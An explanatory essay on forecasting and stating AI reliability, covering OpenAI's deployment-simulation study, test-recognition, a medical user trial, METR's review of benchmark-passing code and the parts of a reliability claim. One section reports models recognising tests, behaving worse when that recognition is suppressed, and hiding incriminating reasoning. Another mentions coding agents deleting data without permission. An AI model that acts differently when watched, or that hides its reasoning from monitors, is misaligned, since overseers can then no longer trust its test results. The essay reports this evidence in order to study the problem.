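A forecast of this kind can go wrong because users start sending different messages, or because the test environment differs from the live service. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again on its own real conversations. This kept the mix of conversations the same, so any difference between the simulated and observed rates had to come from the environment or from chance. They also compared GPT-5.4's simulated replies to these conversations with its simulated replies to GPT-5.2's conversations, where only the mix differed.

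The test environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the test generated replies with different software from the live service, a difference they say they have since fixed. Predicting a rate in use from a test rate requires both the same configuration and typical queries, and here differences in configuration caused more error than untypical queries did. A company that carefully samples its customers' messages can still get a bad forecast if its test setup handles a browser differently from the real service.

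This doesn't mean that the mix of queries matters little in general, because the old and new conversations both came from ChatGPT, only weeks or months apart, and from largely the same kinds of users. Moving a model from a billing desk to a legal department would be a much larger change.

Even within a single release, rates changed from week to week. For the typical category, they varied more while one model was in service than between successive models, although OpenAI also changed system prompts during those weeks. Williams and colleagues suggest using only the most recent conversations. An observed failure rate therefore needs a date as well as a description of the users.

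Realistic test environments are hardest to build for agents, because their work depends on files, websites and other programs. Testing an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff, Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools. They then showed a judge model a real session and a simulated one and asked it which was real. At first the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool responses and read-only copies of network services. One judge model's inability to tell the sessions apart doesn't guarantee that the failure rates are the same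 in both, though for GPT-5.4 they were similar.

### Whether models recognise the test

Replaying real conversations should also make it harder for a model to notice that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read transcripts of its own earlier work and classify each as real use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of the replayed ones. For ordinary benchmarks, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. The benchmarks were often recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

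A model that can spot a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while it works. A monitor flagged GPT-5.2's reasoning as mentioning an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, but in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from tests designed to reveal scheming or cheating.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Researchers at OpenAI write that such recognition has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, showed no misaligned behaviour in one set of Anthropic's tests, but showed it in roughly 8% of cases when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test. The study of deployment simulation shows that replayed conversations look real to GPT-5.2, but it doesn't measure how much recognition distorted the older benchmarks' forecasts.

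Newer models more often notice that they are being tested. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, which several models had produced. A commenter on a forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that a tool error or an unexpected change to a file can prompt such remarks, in real sessions as well as simulated ones.

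Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol when tasks were excluded if either model's reasoning mentioned a test. This check is only partly reassuring, because it detects a model's awareness of being tested only if the model mentions it in its reasoning. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

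### Public conversations as a substitute

People outside OpenAI can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose contributors agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. The average error for the three later releases was a factor of 2.44, against 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts of which of two models would misbehave more were right 63.9% of the time, which is better than guessing but well below the accuracy of forecasts from the private data on large changes.

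The mix of conversations makes a measurable difference here, since the new model and the graders were the same and the queries were two or three years old. Outsiders also can't usually see a model's private reasoning, which the graders read when looking for deception. Without it, the average error in the deception-related categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

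An estimate that is off by a factor of two or three is still useful to someone who knows nothing else. The simulation did not predict rates better than assuming they would stay the same, but that assumption requires the old model's rates, which outside auditors don't have unless the developer publishes them. The billing company also has no earlier rates to use before its first launch. But WildChat consists of conversations with earlier OpenAI models, so it may predict OpenAI's rates better than another developer's, and it provides very little evidence about agents that use tools.

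### What the study leaves out

Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and all use through the programming interface that other companies build on. If the billing assistant ran on an OpenAI model, its conversations would be excluded.

The simulation also regenerates only one reply. A real user would respond to the new model's answer, and the conversation might then go differently. In preliminary experiments, the researchers saw no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

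The study forecasts how often a grader will flag replies, and the same grader marks replies before and after release, so the study can't test whether the grader applies the right standard. If half of the replies it flags for harassment are harmless, both before and after release, a forecast of 40 in 100,000 that matches the outcome will look perfect, although the real rate is 20 in 100,000.

OpenAI says that the method, as run in these experiments, also can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The company was assessing its own products with data that nobody else can inspect. The study's public registration and its unfavourable result against the old rates count in its favour, but they don't replace an independent check.

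### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4, a report on the model's safety testing, gave an early forecast from this method. OpenAI estimated that about 47 in 100,000 outputs would violate its harassment policy (it reported that 99.9534% would not). The later study observed 63 in 100,000, and its revised simulation predicted 37. As far as the figures are comparable, the more realistic simulation was less accurate in this case.

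In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast that about 56 in every 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies would be marked as potential harassment. It called its simulation method experimental and warned of sometimes significant biases. By July, GPT-5.5 had been in use for over two months, long enough for OpenAI to report how the forecast turned out, but its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that changes to the simulation had made a fair comparison infeasible.

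The new card forecast a rate of 8.6 in 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol and found no significant difference in harassment between Sol and GPT-5.5. Most of the drop from 56 must therefore come from changes in how OpenAI measured harassment, not from the models. Anyone who compared the two cards without reading the notes could conclude that the new model harasses people about six times less often.

OpenAI also checked the simulation by replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as deception. These figures measure only how realistic the environment is. They don't include errors caused by users changing what they ask, because the conversations are the same.

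The July card's closest thing to a successful forecast came from a simulation of coding agents used inside the company. It predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously objectionable actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of real staff sessions found an increase of similar size. However, some of the sessions replayed in the simulation came from staff using a near-final version of Sol, so the forecast wasn't based only on use of the older model.

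### Medical advice with and without the user

Replaying a conversation shows the model's reply but not what the patient does next, which is what matters to the patient. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied this in a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Doctors wrote ten scenarios describing someone's symptoms and agreed on the right response to each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a response. The researchers assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models.

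| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

The rate of failure to name a relevant condition rose from 5% when the models were tested alone to over 65% when people used them, a factor of about 13, but the rate of failure to choose the right response rose only from 44% to over 55%. No single correction could have turned the test rates into the rates with users. People with a model also did no better than the control group, so the models' high scores when tested alone gave a false impression of how much they would help.

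The conversations suggest several causes. Participants often left out important symptoms, the models mixed good suggestions with bad ones, and participants didn't always adopt a correct suggestion. The trial therefore tests the premise that test items resemble users' queries, since the models received a complete and tidy description when tested alone, while participants sent whatever they thought relevant. It also tests a person using a model rather than a model alone, which can reveal failures that a benchmark grading only the model's answer would miss, such as a patient reading the right answer and ignoring it.

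Neither medical exam questions nor patients simulated by language models predicted how well people would do. The result for simulated patients raises doubts about benchmarks such as τ-bench, in which a language model plays an airline's customers. A simulated customer may state a request more completely than a real one would, and so make an agent look more reliable than it would be in use.

All three models in the trial date from 2024. A newer model might ask about missing symptoms instead of waiting for the user to mention them. That could narrow the gap considerably, but only another trial with users could show by how much. The participants were also acting out a scenario. Someone with a real headache can notice new symptoms and has more reason to take care, but may also be frightened or in pain. The exact percentages therefore don't apply to real patients, but the trial is good evidence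 that a medical failure rate measured without users can be far too low.

### Code that passes its tests

Programmers often judge a coding agent by whether its code passes automated tests. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives an agent a reported problem from a real open-source project and runs tests to check the proposed fix. The project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care about readable code, consistent style and side effects that no test covers.

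METR, which measured agents' time horizons, compared passing the benchmark's tests with being accepted by project maintainers in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 fixes written by AI agents and said whether they would accept each one. The agents used models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. To allow for the maintainers' strictness and inconsistency, METR also had them review 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. For example, an agent with an acceptance rate of 34% would have an adjusted rate of 50%.

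Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' fixes that passed the tests. On average, the agents' success rate was about 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than by the benchmark. The maintainers' reasons included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and failure to solve the original problem, so the tests had missed some faults that any user would object to.

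This is the best evidence on the premise about graders, because the tests and the maintainers judged the same code. The failure rate changed even though the queries, the configuration and the model's behaviour stayed the same. Reweighting the benchmark's problems couldn't have removed the difference.

An earlier METR study, *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), found a similar gap. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of 18 tasks from open-source projects, but none of the passing code METR reviewed was ready to accept without changes. The larger study is better evidence, because this one had only about seven successes, all by a model from early 2025.

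METR acknowledges limits in both studies. Four maintainers can't represent all software projects, and their decisions in the larger study were hypothetical. Programmers usually revise a first attempt after getting comments, but the agents couldn't, so a rejected fix might have needed only ten more minutes of work. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. For a company that lets agents revise their work after a review, the relevant failure rate is the share of fixes that maintainers still reject after the revision, and the time maintainers spend reviewing also matters.

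## What a reliability claim should state

In the medical trial and METR's review of code, the test scores were accurate but predicted later results poorly, because they left out who would describe the symptoms and who would judge the code. A reliability claim has to include such details so that readers can tell whether it applies to their situation and an independent assessor can check it.

In Zhao's example, the company should accept a version of the billing assistant only if the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a serious failure per billing-dispute conversation is below 2.5%. This bound is a cautious estimate, calculated by a method that gives a figure at or above the true rate in at least 95% of tests. Zhao chose 2.5% as an illustration, not as a recommendation for real services.

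### The parts of a claim

A claim that covers "customers" without describing them can hide a group that the assistant serves badly. Suppose 5% of disputes are in Spanish. If the assistant fails seriously in 30% of those conversations and 0.5% of the others, its overall rate is just under 2%, which is within the limit. The company should say which customers the claim covers and how often they raise each kind of dispute. To protect Spanish speakers in particular, it needs a separate limit for them and enough Spanish conversations to test whether the assistant meets it.

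The claim also has to identify the configuration. Zhao includes the model, system prompt, settings, stored documents, filters, permissions, caching (reusing stored results) and routing (deciding where the service sends each query). *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) lists unannounced updates by a model's provider among the causes of failure in deployed systems. If a company identifies its system only as "our assistant", nobody can check whether customers are using the version it tested.

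A reliability claim must state its unit, because a rate per query can't be converted into a rate per conversation without further information. In Zhao's example, the unit is one conversation about a billing dispute. The claim should also state what the system forgets between conversations. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of Linux, which deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up to supply its random-number generator, so separate runs don't all begin in the same state. Conversations with an assistant that remembers a customer's previous dispute wouldn't all begin in the same state either.

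Zhao counts three things as serious failures: materially incorrect advice, disclosure of private account information and false reports that a dispute is resolved. In a case of incorrect advice that Bajaj describes, Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively, although the airline had no such policy, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from the team behind Rabanser and colleagues' study of agents, reports that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations in τ-bench's customer-service tasks. The team found them by having a language model check full records of the agents' work, because an accuracy score counts a wrong refund and a badly formatted reply equally.

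The company also needs to limit how often the assistant hands disputes to a human. The 2.5% criterion limits only serious failures, so an assistant that handed over every dispute would meet it by never giving wrong advice, but would be useless. Real models do reduce one kind of failure while increasing the other. In a study by Zhou and colleagues that Zhao describes, models trained to follow instructions were correct more often than the models they were built from and avoided fewer questions, but they also gave plausible wrong answers more often.

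A reliability claim should also state the grader's error rate. If a grader misses one serious failure in five, a measured rate of 2% means a true rate of 2.5%. Zhao suggests having experts review a sample of the conversations to measure such errors, and warns that agreement between graders can't reveal a bias they all share. The claim should also name the version of the grading rules, since a new version can change the measured rate even if the service stays the same.

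The claim should also state how the test conversations were chosen. If the company asked staff to invent typical disputes, the result would reflect the staff's ideas about customers. A random sample of real disputes avoids this, but only if the company counts every conversation in it. A program that has run for 10,000 hours without a failure will probably do well for another 10,000. As Daniels and Tudor point out, one should expect more failures from a program that failed ten times in that period, even if its developers fixed all ten faults. So if the company rewrites the system prompt after each bad conversation, it has to test the final version on new conversations rather than just delete the bad ones from the record.

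The remaining parts are the rate itself, with its confidence bound, and the period for which the claim holds. Put together, a claim for the billing assistant might look like this, with details invented to fill out Zhao's example:

| Part | What the claim states |
|---|---|
| Users and profile | Customers who open a billing dispute in the website chat, in English or Spanish, in the mix recorded in September 2026 |
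| Configuration | Version 14 of the service, with a list of the model version, prompt, settings, policy files, filters, permissions and routing |
| Unit | One conversation, with no memory of earlier ones |
| Failure | Materially incorrect advice, disclosure of private account information, or a false report that the dispute is resolved |
| Grader | Billing experts using version 3 of the grading rules, with their measured rate of missed failures |
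| Sample | A number of conversations fixed in advance, chosen at random from a supervised pilot, all counted |
| Rate | Below 2.5%, with 95% confidence |
| Separate limit | The assistant hands over no more than 20% of disputes |
| Validity | Until 31 March 2027, or until a listed part of the service, the grading rules or the mix of customers changes materially |

Zhao presents this approach as a research agenda, and nobody has validated it as a whole. Nobody yet knows whether two assessors who read the same claim would build equivalent tests, or whether the resulting bounds would be right as often as they should be. Zhao also expects that there will sometimes be too little data to judge a claim, for example because a group of users is small or privacy rules restrict access. The proper conclusion in such cases is a more cautious bound or a statement that the evidence doesn't support the claim.

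### How many conversations the test needs

If conversations are independent, the company can meet Zhao's criterion with 119 conversations and no serious failures. The criterion requires that a service with a serious failure rate of 2.5% would have less than a 5% chance of such a record. That chance is 0.975ⁿ for n conversations, which is 5.04% for 118 and 4.9% for 119.

The method can allow for some failures if the test is longer and the company sets the number before it begins. Daniels and Tudor say that the method requires a test with no failures and that any failure means starting again, but this is true only of the simplest version. The last column shows how often a fairly good service, with a true failure rate of 1%, would pass.

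| Serious failures allowed | Conversations needed | Chance that a service with a 1% rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 119 | 30% |
| 1 | 188 | 44% |
| 2 | 250 | 54% |

The shortest test protects customers as well as longer ones, but most services that are comfortably within the limit fail it. A company that expects its assistant to fail in about 1% of conversations should plan a much longer test.

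A service can also have a measured rate below the limit and still not pass. In Zhao's example, the limit is 2.5%, the estimated rate is 1.8% and the upper bound is 2.9%. The evidence does not support acceptance, but it also does not show that the true rate is above the limit. Twelve serious failures in about 670 independent conversations would give those figures. If the proportion of failures stayed the same, the company would need about 1,450 conversations in total to bring the upper bound below the limit.

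These numbers depend on the other parts of the claim. If the grader misses one serious failure in five, the company must show that the *measured* rate is below 2%, which takes 149 clean conversations instead of 119. If many of the conversations concern the same billing error, they provide less evidence than the same number of independent conversations. Repeating the test also weakens the evidence. A company that tried ten versions of an assistant, each with a true rate of 2.5%, would have about a 40% chance of finding one that passed the 119-conversation test by luck. An outsider could discover this only if the claim included the failed attempts.

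Strictly, the 95% describes the test, which a service with a failure rate of 2.5% or more would pass at most 5% of the time. Ladkin and Littlewood describe 95% confidence differently, as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets the condition. An assessor could read it that way if they started out thinking every failure rate equally likely, since after 119 conversations without a failure they should be 95.2% sure that the rate is below 2.5%. An assessor who knew that the last three versions had failed badly should be less sure.

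### Why testing can't show very low rates

The number of failure-free conversations needed for 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the target failure rate. The grading time below assumes an expert needs five minutes per conversation.

| Target rate of serious failures | Failure-free conversations needed | Grading time |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 119 | 10 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 250 hours |
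| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 2,500 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | 250,000 hours |

Ladkin and Littlewood give the same figure of about 30,000 for one failure in 10,000 demands, and 46,000 for 99% confidence. The safety standard IEC 61508 is stricter. According to the table that Daniels and Tudor reproduce from its annex, software for the highest safety level needs 300,000 failure-free demands at 95% confidence. That level covers failure rates from one in 10,000 down to one in 100,000, and the annex bases its figure on the lower rate.

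A large service could collect 30,000 conversations in a few weeks, and a model could do most of the grading. But if the service failed once in 10,000 conversations and the model wrongly flagged one good conversation in 1,000, there would be ten false alarms for each real failure. Experts would have to check every flag and look for failures the model missed.

Testing alone cannot show that a system meets the strictest reliability targets in engineering. Flight-critical electronics, for example, are limited to one failure in a billion hours, and demonstrating this would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of running. Littlewood and Strigini examined this problem in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) and, as Daniels and Tudor report, accepted that nobody can confirm that software has reached such levels. A fleet of aircraft can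 accumulate hours faster than one machine, but only after the fleet is already carrying passengers.

A long clean record also supports a weaker prediction than people tend to think. If the assessor began with every failure rate equally likely and then saw 119 clean conversations, the assessor should see only about a 50% chance that the next 119 will all be clean. The chance is also about 50% that 30,000 clean conversations will be followed by 30,000 more. To predict a long failure-free run with confidence, an assessor needs a clean record much longer than that run, or evidence of another kind.

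Ladkin and Littlewood say that statistical evaluation alone is rarely enough for critical software, and that assessors usually also need to know how the software works and what its requirements were. They add that this knowledge is rarely enough alone either. Nobody can read a language model's weights to find its rules for handling a dispute. But the software around the model is ordinary code, and checking that the assistant has no permission to change accounts takes far less work than grading three million conversations.

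### What standards and laws ask for

The ISO definition of reliability that NIST uses covers part of this list, since anyone who applies it has to state the requirement, the exposure and the conditions. It doesn't mention a grader, a sampling method or a confidence bound, because it defines a property, not how to show that a system has it.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices, in January 2026. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that the draft asks evaluators to state how they intend to use the results and what they are trying to measure. It also asks them to say whether the benchmark measures this directly or only serves as a proxy, to give confidence intervals or standard errors, and to avoid generalising beyond the benchmark's scope. An evaluator who followed this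 advice would supply much of the evidence a reliability claim needs, but could still publish a score that didn't apply to any particular users.

The Princeton comment supports the draft's advice on qualified claims and adds that evaluators should not present a single run as proof of reliable performance, or assume that a more accurate model is also more reliable. It also says they should state whether a system will assist a person or work on its own, since an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough for the first role but not for the second. These requests are sensible, but the team is partly recommending its own measures of consistency and robustness, which don't give a failure rate for a stated group of users.

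A second NIST publication, AI 800-3, separates two quantities that a benchmark score can stand for. NIST's *New Report* calls them benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of questions like them. Estimates of generalized accuracy need wider confidence intervals because the test contains only some of those questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the test without differing significantly on the wider set, so separating the two quantities helps prevent overstating the difference between models. But generalized accuracy applies to the billing assistant only if its customers ask questions like the benchmark's.

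Other official guidance leaves each organisation to connect results with use. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents an August draft of a four-stage method for designing assessments around an organisation's own goals. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), a guide for evaluators, excludes the interpretation of results from its scope.

The EU AI Act is binding, but its duties on accuracy apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. As adopted in 2024, Article 15 requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. The provider must declare the level of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also include the system's intended purpose, expected lifetime and expected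 accuracy, and any foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must describe performance for specific groups of people.

Together, the two articles cover more parts of a claim than NIST's definition does, including the use, the affected groups and the period of validity. But they don't require a confidence bound, a sample size or the grader's error rate, so a provider could declare "97% accurate" based on 40 test cases. Technical standards may close this gap. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that the EU's standardisation committee has not yet published them, and that companies that follow them will be presumed to comply with the law.

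None of this is enforceable yet. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The requirements for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, now apply from 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain both articles. An assistant that only answers billing questions is probably not high-risk, so the company would make its claim only voluntarily or because a customer demanded it.

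### When the developer doesn't know the use

The billing company can describe its customers, but the developer of the underlying model sells it to thousands of companies. Even a developer that replays conversations from its own chatbot learns little about how other companies' customers use the model. The developer therefore can't fill in the first row of the table, and it might respond in four ways.

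It could publish failure rates by type of request and let users apply their own weights. In this invented example, the developer gives a 95% upper bound for each of three types:

| Type of request | Upper bound on failure rate | Share at the billing desk | Share in the legal department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a fact in a short document | 1% | 90% | 20% |
| Find a fact in a long document | 8% | 9% | 50% |
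| Draft an answer with citations | 15% | 1% | 30% |

Weighting the bounds gives at most 1.8% for the billing desk and 8.7% for the legal department. All three bounds hold at once with at least 85% confidence, so a developer that wants 95% for the total has to calculate each bound at a higher confidence level. This option gives each buyer a separate figure from a single set of tests. It requires that the buyer's long documents be like the developer's and that the buyer accept the developer's definition of a failure. Publishing the graded outputs would help with the second requirement. The Princeton comment says that NIST's draft already suggests reporting results item by item and lists the release of full transcripts as an emerging practice.

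Developers could instead agree on a standard profile, as car makers do for fuel consumption. Labels on new cars in the United States give a figure for city driving, a figure for highway driving and a combined figure that weights city driving at 55% and highway driving at 45%. Hardly anyone drives in exactly that proportion, but buyers can compare cars, and the separate figures let them adjust for their own driving. A standard profile would also let buyers compare language models, but developers could design for the test, as some car makers have. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Models can also recognise tests, and their developers can train on public test items. An independent body could reduce the second problem by keeping its test items secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*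 reports that NIST has started a programme of this kind, which will begin with models that handle images as well as text.

Even a well-guarded standard profile can rank two models in the wrong order for a particular buyer. Language model use is also far more varied than driving, so separate standards for tasks such as customer support and contract review would be more useful than a single standard for everything.

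Third, the developer can state an upper bound on the failure rate for all profiles that meet some condition, since a bound over every conceivable use would be uselessly high. With the figures above, it could say that the failure rate is at most 1.7% for anyone who only looks up facts and uses long documents in no more than 10% of requests. A buyer can check a condition like that much more easily than they can measure a full profile.

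Finally, the developer could make no reliability claim and leave testing to the companies that deploy the model. Each company knows its users and requirements, and it controls the rest of the configuration. But thousands of companies would then repeat similar tests, many without the staff to do them well. They also can't see changes the developer makes to the model or its routing.

Failure rates by type of request, with conditional bounds for common uses, seem the best basis for a reliability claim because the rates carry over to services that the developer has never heard of. The deploying company still needs to test its own service. In OpenAI's replay of real conversations, most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the live service, which no table of rates for the bare model would reveal. The company could use the developer's figures to choose between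 models and decide which requests need most attention, then test its service on a hundred or two real conversations. The developer's main duty after publication would be to name each version and announce when it changes.

### Cost

Grading for such claims need not be expensive, although cost is one objection to them. Ten hours of an expert's time is little for a service that handles thousands of disputes. Describing the customers, writing the grading rules and measuring the grader's errors could take weeks, but the company can reuse most of that work in later tests.

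The objection is stronger for small firms and for low-stakes uses. A team that uses a model to suggest product names doesn't need a confidence bound. Bajaj proposes different acceptable failure rates for four classes of use: decision-critical, customer-facing, internal productivity and experimental. The same classes could determine how detailed a claim has to be. An internal tool might need only one sentence on who tested it, on what and how often it failed. For decision-critical uses with very low limits, testing can require prohibitively large samples, as the table of sample sizes shows. A firm that can't test that much should make a weaker claim and restrict what the system can do.

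### Updates

A reliability claim about version 14 may not hold for version 15. Daniels and Tudor hold that any change to the software means repeating the test, unless someone can justify keeping the old results. That requirement is difficult for a service whose model changes every few weeks, since Zhao cites a study by Chen and colleagues that found substantial differences in behaviour between versions of ChatGPT only months apart.

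For a moderate limit on the failure rate, such as 2.5%, the company may as well repeat the original test on each new version instead of testing only the difference between versions. The new version's failure rate can't exceed the old one's by more than the share of conversations in which only the new version fails. Suppose the company has shown that version 14 fails in at most 2% of conversations. If it also shows that version 15 introduces new serious failures in at most 0.5%, version 15's rate is at most 2.5%. But demonstrating the 0.5% with 95% confidence takes 598 conversations without a new failure, five times as many as testing version 15 directly against the 2.5% limit. Combining the two results also lowers the guaranteed confidence to 90%. Comparing versions makes more sense when most replies are identical and a program can set those aside, so that experts grade only the rest.

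Zhao suggests light monitoring between full tests. Monitoring needs different rules from acceptance. If the company repeated the 119-conversation test every month and acted on any serious failure, a service with a steady serious-failure rate of 1% would trigger an alarm in about 70% of months. Staff would spend much of the year investigating failures that didn't indicate any decline. If the company raised the alarm threshold, it would take longer to notice a real decline.

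Monitoring also misses failures. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in a NIST report on deployed AI systems, say that best practices and validated methods for monitoring are still at an early stage. Of 36 publicly documented incidents that Bajaj examined, people discovered 53% only through audits, complaints or manual checks, often weeks later. Incidents that become public are not a random sample, so the percentage doesn't describe AI services in general. Bajaj also cites a case in which a system's measured accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five periods while the variety of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5, a change that a company monitoring only accuracy would have missed.

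Renewing a claim is inconvenient, but without the version and the date, readers can't tell how old the result is. A company can renew its claims less often by fixing the model version where its provider allows that, and by grouping its own changes into a few releases a year.

### Narrow claims

A reliability claim could be too specific to be useful. If it covered only disputes about late fees, raised in English by customers in one city in September, a customer with a double charge would learn nothing from it. This is a practical example of the reference-class problem, and the company has to decide how broadly to describe its cases.

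A claim that covers more people doesn't require a larger sample of conversations. A random sample of 119 from all the company's services supports a claim about all of them just as well as 119 late-fee disputes support a claim about late fees. But the broader claim is about the average failure rate across services. A service that handled 2% of the conversations could fail in every one of them without raising the overall rate above 2.5%, as long as the other services rarely failed.

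The company can publish the broad figure and add separate limits for the groups and requests where a failure would do the most harm. Each limit requires its own sample, so ten would take at least 1,190 conversations. The company therefore has reason to choose them carefully and to disclose which groups it has not tested separately.
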